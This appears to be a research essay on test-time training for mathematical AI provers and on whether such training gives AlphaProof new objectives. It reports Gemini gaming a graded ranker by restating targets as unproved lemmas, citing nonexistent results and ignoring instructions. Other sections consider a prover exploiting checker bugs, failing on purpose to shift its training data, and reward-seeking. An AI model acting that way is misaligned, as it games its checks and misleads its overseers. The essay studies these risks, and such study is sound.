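The 73% and 90% aren't quite comparable, because a question counted as solved if the model got it right at any point during test-time training. Simonds and Yoshiyama also report that this training beat 100 ordinary attempts per question, but it used more compute, since 100 training steps in batches of 128 generate far more than 100 outputs. A more informative comparison started from the original model, without the general training on past exams. In that case, test-time training solved none of the extra questions. Practice on one problem's variants seems to work only for a model that is already fairly good at the subject.

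Simonds and Yoshiyama call their test-time step TTRL, a name it shares with an unrelated method from 2025. As *Learning to Discover at Test Time* explains, the other TTRL trains on a whole set of test questions and uses majority voting in place of an answer key. The model attempts each question many times, and attempts that give the most common answer earn the reward. With no checker, the method depends on the majority being right. If 30 of 64 attempts give the answer 12 and 20 give the correct answer, 15, training will make 12 more common. The method also needs short answers that a program can compare, whereas two correct proofs of a theorem rarely match.

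### Rewarding the best attempt

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (January 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single problem without using variants. The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 120 billion parameters. Training takes 50 steps of 512 attempts each and costs about $500.

This is possible because the problems have graded scores. One task is to write a program that runs as fast as possible on a graphics chip. Another is Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where the goal is to find a certain constant in number theory. Nobody knows its exact value, but any function of a suitable kind proves an upper bound on it. Each attempt is a program that constructs such a function, and a smaller upper bound earns a higher reward. Most attempts set no record, but the model can still learn from how close each one comes.

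Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward because people will keep using the trained policy. Here the goal is one excellent solution, and the paper calls the policy "merely a means towards this end". A policy that usually does badly is fine if it sets a record once. At the end of a run, the system returns the best solution it found, not the trained model.

The training objective reflects this. For attempts a that start from an earlier solution s, with reward R, it is

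$$J_\beta = \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_a\!\left[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\right]\right].$$

The exponential makes high rewards count for much more than moderate ones, and β sets how much more. With a very small β, the objective ranks policies by their average reward. As β grows, it comes to rank them only by their highest reward.

Suppose a cautious policy always scores 0.7, while a risky one scores 0.5 nine times out of ten and 1.0 the rest of the time. The risky policy has the lower average, 0.55. With β = 2, the objective is still higher for the cautious policy (1.40 versus 1.16), but with β = 10 it is higher for the risky one (7.76 versus 7.00). In 512 attempts the risky policy is almost certain to score 1.0 at least once, so it is the better choice for finding a record. No single β worked well on every task, so TTT-Discover adjusts β for each starting solution.

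TTT-Discover also builds on its own earlier solutions. At each step it picks eight of them and tries 64 times to improve each one. The selection rule resembles the one in AlphaProof's tree search, but it ranks a solution by its best descendant so far rather than by the average.

The table compares TTT-Discover with the best human results and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training, which is as many attempts as TTT-Discover makes in total.

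| Task | Best human | 25,600 attempts, no training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation bound (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation bound (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Graphics-chip program, microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Scheduling contest, millions of points | 847.7 | 772.4 | 848.4 |
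| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover did not set a record on every problem. On the second autocorrelation problem, it did not beat the 0.9610 already reached by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches with fixed models. On another GPU task, which isn't in the table, its programs were no faster than the best human-written one.

The comparison with independent attempts makes training look more powerful than it is, because those attempts all start from scratch, while TTT-Discover also gets to improve its earlier solutions. The team separated the two effects on the graphics-chip task:

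| Attempts start from | Training objective | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch | no training | 5,352 |
| Scratch | average reward | 5,329 |
| Scratch | best attempt | 5,274 |
| Earlier solutions | no training | 2,061 |
| Earlier solutions | average reward | 1,986 |
| Earlier solutions | best attempt, fixed β | 1,484 |
| Earlier solutions | best attempt, adjusted β | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions cut the time by about 60% without any training. Training added almost nothing when attempts started from scratch, and ordinary training on the average reward helped only slightly even when attempts built on earlier solutions. But training with the new objective while building on earlier solutions cut the time by a further 42%. These figures come from a single task, so the proportions could be quite different on other tasks.

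The objective would be much less useful in Lean. Suppose the reward is 1 for a proof and 0 for a failure, and an attempt succeeds with probability p. For one starting point, the objective becomes

$$J_\beta = \log\!\left(1 + p\,(e^\beta - 1)\right),$$

which rises whenever p does. So it ranks policies exactly as the average reward would, since no success is better than any other. If all 512 attempts fail, they get equal weight and the model learns nothing from the reward. The team names problems with sparse or all-or-nothing rewards as the most important direction for future work. AlphaProof's variants are one answer to this difficulty.

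### Curiosity and written notes

Favouring the best attempts may lead the model to abandon an approach that scores badly at first but would have succeeded later. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) adds a reward for surprise to try to prevent this.

A small extra network watches the language model write and tries to predict how the model's internal state will change with each new token. When the model writes a token that wasn't its most likely choice, training adjusts the task reward by

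$$\tilde A = A_{\text{task}} + \eta\, b,$$

where b is large if the extra network's prediction was poor and negative if it was unusually good. The weight η shrinks over the run, so the model explores more at the beginning.

Feng and colleagues compared this with the same training without the bonus, averaging three runs. The curiosity bonus improved the results on five of six mathematical tasks and tied on the sixth, where both methods matched the best known result. The largest gain was in constructing a matrix of 1s and −1s with a large determinant, where the score rose from 0.785 to 0.928 with a 235-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.581 to 0.605 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

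The comparison slightly favors curiosity because Feng and colleagues tried several starting values of η on most of the tasks and kept the best one for each, while the version without the bonus had no equivalent setting to tune. On some tasks, the largest starting value did worse than no curiosity. They are also careful not to equate surprise with originality. Their measure of variety compares programs by length, number of lines and the characters they contain, so it doesn't show whether two programs use different mathematical ideas.

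CURIO in its present form wouldn't help a prover whose every attempt fails. Its curiosity bonus doesn't depend on success, but CURIO discards any group of attempts with identical rewards before it applies the bonus.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the weights need to change at all. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, another October 2026 paper, they replaced training with written notes. Every few steps, the model reviews its recent attempts and records guidelines on practical matters, such as what makes a program crash, and strategies, which describe ideas that have improved a score. Before the next attempts, it picks strategies that might suit each solution and works out how to apply them.

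The notes gave better scores than training on all five mathematical tasks. On the three tasks where Liu and colleagues measured the cost, the notes also took 83–85% less computation. However, they copied the scores for training from earlier papers and did not rerun it, and some of the differences are tiny. The overlap problem shows how little they may mean. All of these results use the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

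| Method | Reported by | Bound (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Search without training or notes | Liu and colleagues | 0.380957 |
| TTT-Discover | *Learning to Discover at Test Time* | 0.380932 |
| TTT-Discover, average of three runs | Feng and colleagues | 0.380995 |
| CURIO, average of three runs | Feng and colleagues | 0.380932 |
| Notes without training | Liu and colleagues | 0.380927 |

The two results for TTT-Discover differ by 0.000063, about twelve times the gap between notes and training in Liu and colleagues' comparison. In one of them, training does worse than plain search. The scores on this problem therefore don't show which method is best. The savings in compute are much larger and more convincing.

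Combining notes with training didn't help. On the second autocorrelation problem, notes alone reached 0.9492, while notes plus training reached 0.9441, slightly below the 0.9448 of plain search. The same model writes both the programs and the notes, so training on program scores may have made it worse at reviewing its own work.

In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train only a small model, which suggests changes in natural language. A larger model with fixed weights turns each suggestion into a program. On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces, this scored 83.2 with gpt-oss-120b as the larger model. Training gpt-oss-120b itself scored 83.7 but cost more than twice as much. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with a stronger fixed model raised the score to 91.9, a far bigger change than came from choosing a different model to train.

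### Formal proof after AlphaProof

Harmonic's Lean prover, *Aristotle*, is the closest successor to AlphaProof's method. It trains on lemmas that could form part of the proof, instead of on variants in general. A language model writes an informal proof of the target, splits it into lemmas with very short proofs and translates them into Lean. The prover then attempts the lemmas and the target. If the target is still unproved, the system can retrain the prover on those attempts, and the language model revises the list of lemmas.

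Aristotle keeps the lemmas it has proved as well as the new weights, so later proofs can use the lemmas directly. AlphaProof does not keep its lemmas this way, as far as its published descriptions show. The Harmonic team says retraining still helps Aristotle because techniques from one proof plan carry over to lemmas from another. It also helps with problems that involve unfamiliar definitions, for which Lean's library has few ready-made facts, because the prover learns from its early attempts to combine basic steps more reliably.

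Google DeepMind took a different approach with AlphaProof Nexus, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran it on 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years.

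Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, does the main work in Nexus. It writes a proof in Lean with gaps and then tries to fill them. It can send a gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. In one of the solved problems, A is the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B is the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B have positive lower density, which roughly means that they make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to any large limit.

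In the session that Tsoukalas and colleagues show, Gemini guessed that the answer was no and divided the proof into four claims. AlphaProof proved three but failed on the main one. Gemini then split that claim into smaller steps: find powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, and study the gaps between the sums at those scales. AlphaProof proved all the remaining steps.

Tsoukalas and colleagues state that AlphaProof did not use test-time training in this work because they preferred to spend the compute on the language model. AlphaProof typically ran 400 simulations for each gap, compared with the 16,000 that a statement could probably receive during test-time training. Thomas Hubert and Eric Wieser from the AlphaProof team both worked on Nexus, so the choice was not due to a lack of expertise.

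The likely cost makes the choice easy to understand. AlphaProof used about 27.5 TPU-hours per problem in Nexus, which Tsoukalas and colleagues price at $60. At the same rate, the 500 TPU-days of the largest benchmark runs would cost about $26,000 per problem, and even 50 TPU-days would cost about $2,600. (The benchmark runs may have used different chips, so these are rough figures.)

Nexus learns from failed attempts without changing any weights. It stores unfinished proofs, and a cheaper language model ranks them by how promising they look. The ranking gives the search a graded score, which Lean alone can't provide, though Lean must still accept the final proof. Nexus also stores the result for every gap that AlphaProof has settled, so it never has to prove the same one twice.

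A language model's graded score is easier to fool than Lean. In many of the highest-ranked failures, Gemini had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words. It kept doing this after the team told it not to. In others, the lemma was supposedly a known result from the literature, but no such result existed. These attempts may have misled the search, but none could count as a solution because each had a gap.

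A much simpler agent, with no AlphaProof, ranking or shared store of proofs, also solved all nine problems. In this agent, Gemini edited a Lean file, read the error messages, left a comment about what it had learned and tried again. It cost two to five times as much as the full system on two of the harder problems, but about half as much on most of the others that Tsoukalas and colleagues compared in detail. Neither AlphaProof's tree search alone nor the simple agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

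Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the nine problems because the full system had solved them, so the comparison can't show how many of the other 344 the simple agent would have solved, or whether it would have solved all nine in a first run over the whole list. It also doesn't test AlphaProof with test-time training. But it does show that by 2026 a strong general model with access to Lean could solve problems far too hard for a specialized prover's ordinary search. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift away from specialized trained systems towards simple loops around general models.

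### Rewarding the generator

In LADDER, and apparently in AlphaProof, the model that writes the variants gets no feedback on which ones were useful. Other systems reward the generator as well as the prover. The best-known early example is the Self-play Theorem Prover, which Dong and Ma (2025) describe in *STP*. It uses one language model both as a conjecturer, which writes new statements, and as a prover, which tries to prove them. The prover learns from its successful proofs, as in ordinary expert iteration. The conjecturer learns from earlier statements that the prover could only just prove, not from those it always or never proves. The conjecturer therefore has to write harder statements as the prover improves.

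The system trains on a large collection of theorems rather than a single target. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), which describes a later prover, it practises on both the original theorems and the new conjectures. Dong and Ma report that it proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large set of machine-translated problems, while the previous best result with expert iteration was 13.1%. It also solved 8 of 644 Putnam problems. These scores are old now, but more than doubling the earlier LeanWorkbook result was a strong sign that new statements can help when a fixed list no longer yields new proofs.

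This conjecturer would be hard to use on a single unsolved problem. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), its input is a theorem, the theorem's proof and a lemma from that proof, so it builds on what the prover can already prove. An unsolved target has no proof to supply, so nothing directs the new conjectures towards it. The generator that Bailey and colleagues trained starts from unsolved targets, which makes it a better model for what a rewarded version of AlphaProof's generator might look like.

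The same theoretical paper studies when this kind of self-play keeps expanding what a prover can do. It treats theorems as points in a network, with a weight w(x, y) for how closely two theorems are related. From theorem x, the conjecturer moves to theorem y with probability

$$P(x,y) = \frac{w(x,y)}{\sum_z w(x,z)}.$$

The paper gives conditions under which the prover learns to prove more theorems in each round. One is that the network is well enough connected, and this is the difficult condition for someone with a single target. If only a few unlikely chains of conjectures lead from what the prover knows to the target, the prover could keep proving new theorems for a long time without getting closer to it.

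The weights in this model are also symmetric, so w(x, y) = w(y, x). This symmetry doesn't describe a generator like LADDER's, whose prompts favour easier problems. The theory is therefore a better guide to open-ended exploration than to practice for one problem.

Training the generator can also cause problems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that the Self-play Theorem Prover's conjectures tend to collapse onto a few topics, even when they start from varied theorems, and that training can become unstable as the mix of statements changes. Rewarding difficulty alone does not prevent the collapse, because a narrow topic can supply any number of statements that are just hard enough. Bailey and colleagues' extra reward for relevance and clarity addresses the collapse more directly.

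## Whether training on variants adds an objective

In a test-time run, the people in charge want a proof of one statement, the target. The network practises mostly on other statements, and it gets the same kind of reward for proving them. Whether this adds an objective depends on what one means by the word:

- The task is to prove the target, and variants leave it unchanged.
- The training objective is the quantity that the weight updates increase. Variants widen it a lot, because most of the updates come from them.
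- A learned goal is something the network itself might represent and use to choose tactics. No published evidence shows whether AlphaProof's network has one.
- The whole pipeline includes the people who choose the target, the model that writes the variants, the matchmaker, the prover and the rule for stopping. It still works towards a single proof, because a run ends when Lean accepts one.

### The training objective as a formula

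Let x₀ be the target and V the set that contains the target and all its variants. At time t, the matchmaker picks statement x with probability wₜ(x). Let G(x) be the return from an attempt at x, with some large fixed penalty for a failure. Training then roughly increases

$$J_t(\theta)=\sum_{x\in V} w_t(x)\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[G(x)]\qquad\text{for } t<\tau,$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and τ is the time at which the run stops. That happens when Lean accepts a proof of x₀ or the compute runs out.

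The task has a different formula. What the designers want from a run is a high value of

$$P(\text{Lean accepts a proof of } x_0 \text{ before the compute runs out}).$$

The probabilities wₜ change as results come in. Once the prover reliably proves a variant, the matchmaker rarely chooses it, so the variant contributes almost nothing to the sum. So no single fixed quantity increases over the whole run. The stopping time τ determines how long training lasts, but no update depends on how close the run is to stopping.

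The policy learns by imitating successful proofs, so a statement's share of the updates depends on more than how often the matchmaker picks it. If the system stores every tactic from each successful proof and samples them evenly, the share is proportional to

$$w(x)\,p(x)\,\ell(x),$$

where p(x) is the chance that an attempt succeeds and ℓ(x) is the number of tactics in the proof. The table applies this to 10,000 attempts with invented numbers. The last column allows for the quarter of each batch that comes from older examples.

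| Statements | Attempts | Success rate | Tactics per proof | New training pairs | Share of each batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 500 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% |
| Special cases | 4,000 | 30% | 8 | 9,600 | 55% |
| Possible lemmas | 2,500 | 20% | 4 | 2,000 | 12% |
| False variants | 1,000 | 40% | 2 | 800 | 5% |
| Generalizations | 2,000 | 2% | 15 | 600 | 3% |
| Older examples | – | – | – | – | 25% |

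The target's zero doesn't depend on the invented numbers, because the first proof of the target ends the run. (There could be exceptions. If AlphaProof saves subgoals that it proved during failed searches, as HyperTree Proof Search did, the target could supply some training pairs that way.)

A network can score higher than another on the training objective yet be less likely to prove the target. Suppose one network succeeds in 90% of its attempts at variants but can never prove the target. Another succeeds in only 50% of its attempts at variants but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving the target on each attempt. If 5% of attempts go to the target, the overall success rates are 85.5% and 47.5%, so the first network scores higher on the training objective. But with 1,000 attempts at the target, the second has a 63% chance of proving it. Training on variants is worthwhile only if progress on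 them usually comes with progress on the target.

### What the formula leaves out

The return formula does not measure whether a variant helps with the target. A four-tactic proof has a return of −4 whether it proves the crucial lemma or an irrelevant statement.

The formula has no term for later problems either. An update could improve the network on this target's variants and make it much worse at the rest of mathematics without lowering Jₜ. The older examples in each batch guard against this, but they are a separate part of the training objective and concern neither the target nor its variants. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* has a comparable part, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, although its method also needs to solve only one problem.

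The return also leaves out compute, since it depends on the number of tactics and not on the time they take. The matchmaker's settings limit the search, but these limits affect training only indirectly, because a proof that would take too long to find never becomes a training example.

Finally, everything the formula measures happens inside Lean, where the prover's only actions are tactics.

### The case that variants are only means

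One can argue that training on variants adds no substantive objective. DeepMind generated the variants to help prove the target, a purpose Hubert and colleagues describe as "problem-specific adaptation". As in main training, every reward is for a proof or disproof that Lean has checked. The weight updates serve only the target problem, as *AlphaProof and the IMO* also describes.

Rute's account of the method supports this view. If training is a way to share results between separate searches, then the weights work as a memory for one very long search. Storing useful intermediate results doesn't give a search program a second objective.

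This argument is convincing for the pipeline but weaker for the network. A memory that only stored results would leave the policy's training objective unchanged, but AlphaProof stores them by training the policy to succeed on variants. In the published descriptions, the network's input is a proof state, with nothing to mark whether the statement is the target or practice. Variants are a means to proving the target in the designers' plan and the stopping rule, but training rewards a proof of a variant whether or not it helps prove the target.

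Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. For AlphaProof, the belief is that practice on these variants will lead to a proof of the target. If that belief is wrong, the run will probably just waste compute, because a system that gets very good at useless variants still produces only correct proofs. The same mistake could do more harm in a system whose rewarded actions affected people directly.

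### Whether the network could have its own goal

A trained network might pursue something other than its training objective, or nothing at all.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supply the usual terms. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but searches for nothing, so it isn't an optimizer, though the person who designed it was. Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that do well on what they call the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, it has an objective of its own, the mesa-objective. Assuming the network searches perfectly, they write the relation as

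$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)].$$

Training selects weights by the behaviour they produce, so it can't distinguish between two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door.

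A prover's possible goals overlap in the same way. It might have learned to prove the given statement, to empty Lean's list of open goals, or to get the checker to report success. These goals lead to the same tactics unless the checker has a bug. Training on variants doesn't distinguish them, because the same checker verifies every variant.

Training on variants at test time would more likely narrow any goal the network already had than broaden it. The network had trained on some 80 million statements before it attempted the target problem, and variants of one olympiad problem are a narrow set by comparison. The best argument that variants could add something to a learned goal is that a network practising on thousands of different statements needs methods that work on all of them. If it learned any goal, "prove whatever statement comes up" would fit that training better than "prove this one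 statement".

AlphaProof as a whole is clearly an optimizer by this definition, because its hand-written tree search looks for tactics with a high estimated return. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that built-in search of this kind reduces the benefit of learning another search inside the network. They also suggest pairing built-in search with a model trained to predict the base objective. Training would then favour accurate predictions, even where an inaccurate one led to better actions. AlphaProof's value estimate fits this description, but its policy doesn't, because it learns which tactics to propose and nothing restricts how the network arrives at them.

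Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show why varied tasks might favour learned search. Let P be the total amount of optimization that training can do, N the number of situations that need different behaviour, x the amount of search the network does for itself, and f(x) the cost of training it to do that much. Training then favours the x that maximizes

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

The first term is the amount of tuning that training can give each situation. It shrinks as N grows, but the network can apply its own search to any situation. With P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², chosen here for illustration, the best x is 5 when N = 10 and 50 when N = 100.

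Main training covered many areas of mathematics, so its N is large. The variants of one problem share many methods, so their N is probably much smaller, however many variants there are. On this model, a search inside AlphaProof's network would more likely have come from main training, and test-time training would mostly have tuned the network's choice of tactics. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model relies on questionable assumptions. One is that each situation needs completely different behaviour, which isn't true of olympiad problems.

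### Whether the network would seek reward

A trained system might learn to pursue reward itself. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against expecting this by default. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, but this doesn't imply that the trained system represents reward or wants it. In Turner's example, someone presses a button to reward a robot when it puts trash in a can. This strengthens whatever led the robot to pick up the trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still hasn't been rewarded for pressing it. In AlphaProof, reward could similarly strengthen a tendency to call the inequality solver with certain hints, which requires no concept of reward.

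Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He argued that a system that understands its situation well will tend to score higher by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first approach over time. Lukas Finnveden added that this is more plausible when the reward always differs slightly from the task. For instance, a system trained on human ratings can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like.

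Steven Byrnes replied to Christiano that a system may acquire task completion as a goal from its first few examples, before it encounters any case where earning reward differs from completing the task. If capable enough by then, it may avoid such cases.

Christiano's argument is weaker for a prover than for a chatbot. Lean checks the proofs, so there is no rater to please, and apart from exploiting bugs in the checker, the way to get the reward is to finish the proof. A network that sought reward would therefore propose nearly the same tactics as one that had only learned to finish proofs, so training would do little to favour it. An exploitable bug in the checker would change this, but a network that habitually used the bug wouldn't necessarily be seeking reward, since it could have learned the habit as just another tactic.

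A co-author of Hubinger and colleagues' paper also replied, arguing that it already contained Turner's basic idea. In their view, people can call reward an objective or not, as long as they recognize that it affects the system only through training and doesn't specify the system's own goal. This seems right for AlphaProof. Calling Jₜ a "training objective" is harmless if nobody then assumes that the network pursues it.

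In 2023 Turner limited the essay's claims to methods that learn a policy directly from reward, without planning, whereas AlphaProof plans. In *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion of Turner's essay, one contributor argues that AlphaZero optimizes for reward, since its search chooses moves by their predicted value plus a bonus for exploration. The same is true of AlphaProof's search. But people wrote that search, and it works the same way whether or not the prover trains on variants.

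Another contributor argues that a network can learn to seek reward even when trained by a method that doesn't plan. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to choose left, and keeps choosing left even if the reward moves to the right lever after training ends. A network that receives a record of its past rewards can learn to detect such a change. It might go unrewarded five times and then switch levers, although its weights stay fixed.

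In the published descriptions, AlphaProof's network receives no such record. The contributor notes that a constantly trained network might learn to use the changes in its own weights as a record instead. It would need many similar changes to learn this, but AlphaProof appears to start each target from the same general model. So this route to reward-seeking looks unlikely, though the published design doesn't rule it out.

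### Who chooses the variants

People choose the target. An apparently fixed language model writes most of the variants, and the matchmaker picks among them by fixed rules, so nothing in a test-time run seems to reward the language model. Its variants can still strongly affect what the network learns. If most of them are two-variable inequalities, the network will mostly practice on those, whether or not that helps.

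Rewarding the variant generator would add a second training objective. Suppose the generator earned 1 − p for a variant that the prover solves with probability p, and nothing if the prover never solves it. A variant with p = 0.1 would earn 0.9, and one with p = 0.9 would earn 0.1. This favours variants that are hard but solvable, like those rewarded in the Self-play Theorem Prover. Neither this reward nor the prover's own depends on relevance, so a useful lemma and an irrelevant puzzle with equal p would earn the same. The designers could add a reward for relevance, but Lean can't measure that, so they would need another judge, and the system's rewards would no longer all be for checked proofs.

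It also matters whether the prover and the generator are separate models. If they are, the prover still learns only from proofs, although the generator's reward influences which proofs it learns from. If one model does both jobs, as in the Self-play Theorem Prover, it is much closer to a single system with two objectives.

A curiosity reward like CURIO's would go further by changing the solver's own reward. If the bonus had a large weight, training could favour a surprising attempt over a more successful one. Hubert and colleagues list only two terms in the prover's loss, one for predicting tactics and one for predicting the return. AlphaProof's search has an exploration term, but it only affects which tactics the search tries, and the network is not rewarded for trying something new.

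### Rewards for changing one's own training data

A learner can also gain an unintended incentive without any change to its reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the distribution of their own inputs. A news recommender could become more accurate by predicting its users' clicks better or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. Such shifts can be harmless or even useful, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it warns about.

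Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. They call the incentive revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move:

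| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 immediately, but it lowers the next reward by 1. A program that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The program was supposed to maximize only its immediate reward, so defecting was the intended behavior. Ordinary training almost always produced a program that defected.

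Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many programs at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Programs that happened to cooperate tended to score well because of their earlier moves, so the outer loop copied them. The programs often learned to cooperate when the population was large, even though the reward and the inner training method hadn't changed. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop improved accuracy but also made users' interests change faster and further.

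Moving the programs between copies of the environment largely removed the effect in the game, because a program no longer benefited from its own earlier cooperation. Moving them didn't work well in the news simulation.

AlphaProof constantly changes its own training data, because its results determine which statements the matchmaker picks next. This may create an incentive to fail on purpose. Suppose that, as guessed earlier, the matchmaker gives a weight of 1 to statements with mixed results and 0.001 to those the prover always proves. A prover that failed half of its attempts at an easy statement would be given it 1,000 times as often and prove it 500 times as often. If its score were the total number of proofs in a run, these deliberate failures could raise it.

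AlphaProof's published design gives it no known way to learn to fail on purpose. The return covers one episode, and a deliberate failure produces no proof for the policy to imitate. Hubert and colleagues describe one learner, with no outer loop that selects the best of a population of networks. Their supplement gives the final settings but not how the team chose them, so the team could have selected among training runs. But selecting runs by their success on a fixed benchmark wouldn't reward deliberate failure, because the prover's results don't change which problems are in the benchmark.

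The lack of an outer loop isn't a complete guarantee. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward for each action, without an outer loop and set to consider only immediate rewards. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its previous move affected its reward, but it couldn't observe that move. When it cooperated, it had usually cooperated on the previous move too, so cooperation looked better than it was.

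That mistake is hard to make in AlphaProof, because the number of tactics needed to finish a proof depends on the current proof state, which the network receives as input, and not on how the matchmaker picked the statement. The problem would be more likely to appear in a trained generator, particularly if an outer loop kept the generators that received the most reward over many rounds. Such a generator could increase its reward by keeping the prover weak in some area, where it could keep writing statements of the right difficulty.

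### What only the trained network could show

The published design shows that the training objective covers more than the target problem and contains no reward for curiosity or for anything outside Lean, but it can't show what the network learned.

A good first test would be to give the general network and the network from the end of a test-time run variants that have two known proofs, a short one and a longer one that uses the target's key idea. If the specialized network produced the longer proof more often than the general one, that might mean it was working towards the target even while proving something else. But the idea might also have appeared in hundreds of other proofs it was trained on. To separate these explanations, one could train a third network on unrelated statements whose proofs use the same tactics equally often.

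A test for reward-seeking would need a checker designed to accept some invalid proofs and reject some valid ones, and the network would need a way to learn which. By Turner's definition, a reward-seeker would reliably choose an invalid proof that earned the reward over a valid one that didn't. The usual proof state contains no information about the checker's faults, so the experimenters would have to add it. A network trained only on proof states and tactics might not be able to use that information, and could fail the test for that reason.

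Behaviour alone therefore won't settle whether training on variants adds an objective, and researchers would also have to look inside the network. They could search for an internal signal that tracked progress towards the target problem during work on variants, then alter that signal and see whether the network chose different tactics. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that such work is difficult because there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer to test a network against. For AlphaProof, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a goal in a network that proposes one tactic at a time and leaves the planning to a separate search.

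## What the episode and compute limits constrain

AlphaProof's network works under fixed limits, regardless of any goals it may have learned. Each attempt ends, each search has a maximum number of simulations, and each problem has a compute budget. A run stops when Lean accepts a proof of the target, and the next problem apparently starts from the general model's weights again. Most of these limits restrict how much work the system does. The network can also act only by proposing Lean tactics, which limits what its work can affect.

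### The end of an episode

A tactic receives credit only for results within the same attempt. Suppose one attempt proves a two-variable inequality with an unusual hint, and a later attempt uses the same hint to prove the target. If the longest branch of each proof has four tactics, each proof receives a return of −4. The first proof gets no extra credit for making the second possible, and it would have led to the same update if the second attempt had failed.

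The second attempt still benefits, because it runs on changed weights. Leaving out the value estimate and the older examples, the update after attempt k is roughly

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta\sum_{(s,a)\in D_k}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where η is the step size and Dₖ contains the state–tactic pairs from the proof that attempt k found. If the attempt failed, Dₖ is empty. Everything in the sum comes from attempt k, but attempt k + 1 starts from the result. Learning therefore passes from one episode to the next even though reward doesn't.

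Habits can spread this way without being rewarded. Hubert and colleagues print six proofs, each for a different problem, and four of them use `and` as a variable name. Few people would choose that name, since Lean already uses it for a logical operation. The return doesn't depend on names, so the most likely explanation is that some early successful proofs happened to contain it and the network imitated them.

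Within an attempt, a tactic can pass information to later tactics by adding named hypotheses to the proof state. Space for this is limited, because during fine-tuning the network read at most 1,024 tokens of proof state and wrote at most 64 tokens per tactic. The next attempt begins with a fresh proof state, so a plan that spanned several attempts would have to be stored in the weights, and the policy learns only from successful proofs.

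### Caps on search and compute

The cap on simulations prevents very long single searches but still allows a long effort made up of many searches. At the compute rate given in *Formal Conjectures*, 500 TPU-days would be enough for about 15,000 searches of 16,000 simulations each, if none of that compute went to training. The cap also doesn't limit the computation within each simulation, which can be large when a tactic calls a solver.

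The compute budget for the whole problem limits this repetition, which rules out any proof that would take more search and training than the budget allows. The budget must also have ended the run on most olympiad combinatorics problems, since AlphaProof never found a proof for them. But neither the episode limit nor the compute budget forbids any particular tactic, so a harmful action that took only one simulation would fit within both.

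### The end of a run

AlphaProof ends a run once Lean accepts a proof, which removes a difficulty that Nick Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on the book, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still use more resources to become surer that there are ten, so even this modest goal gives it no reason to stop. A network with the goal of proving the target might similarly keep checking, but in AlphaProof the network doesn't decide when the run ends.

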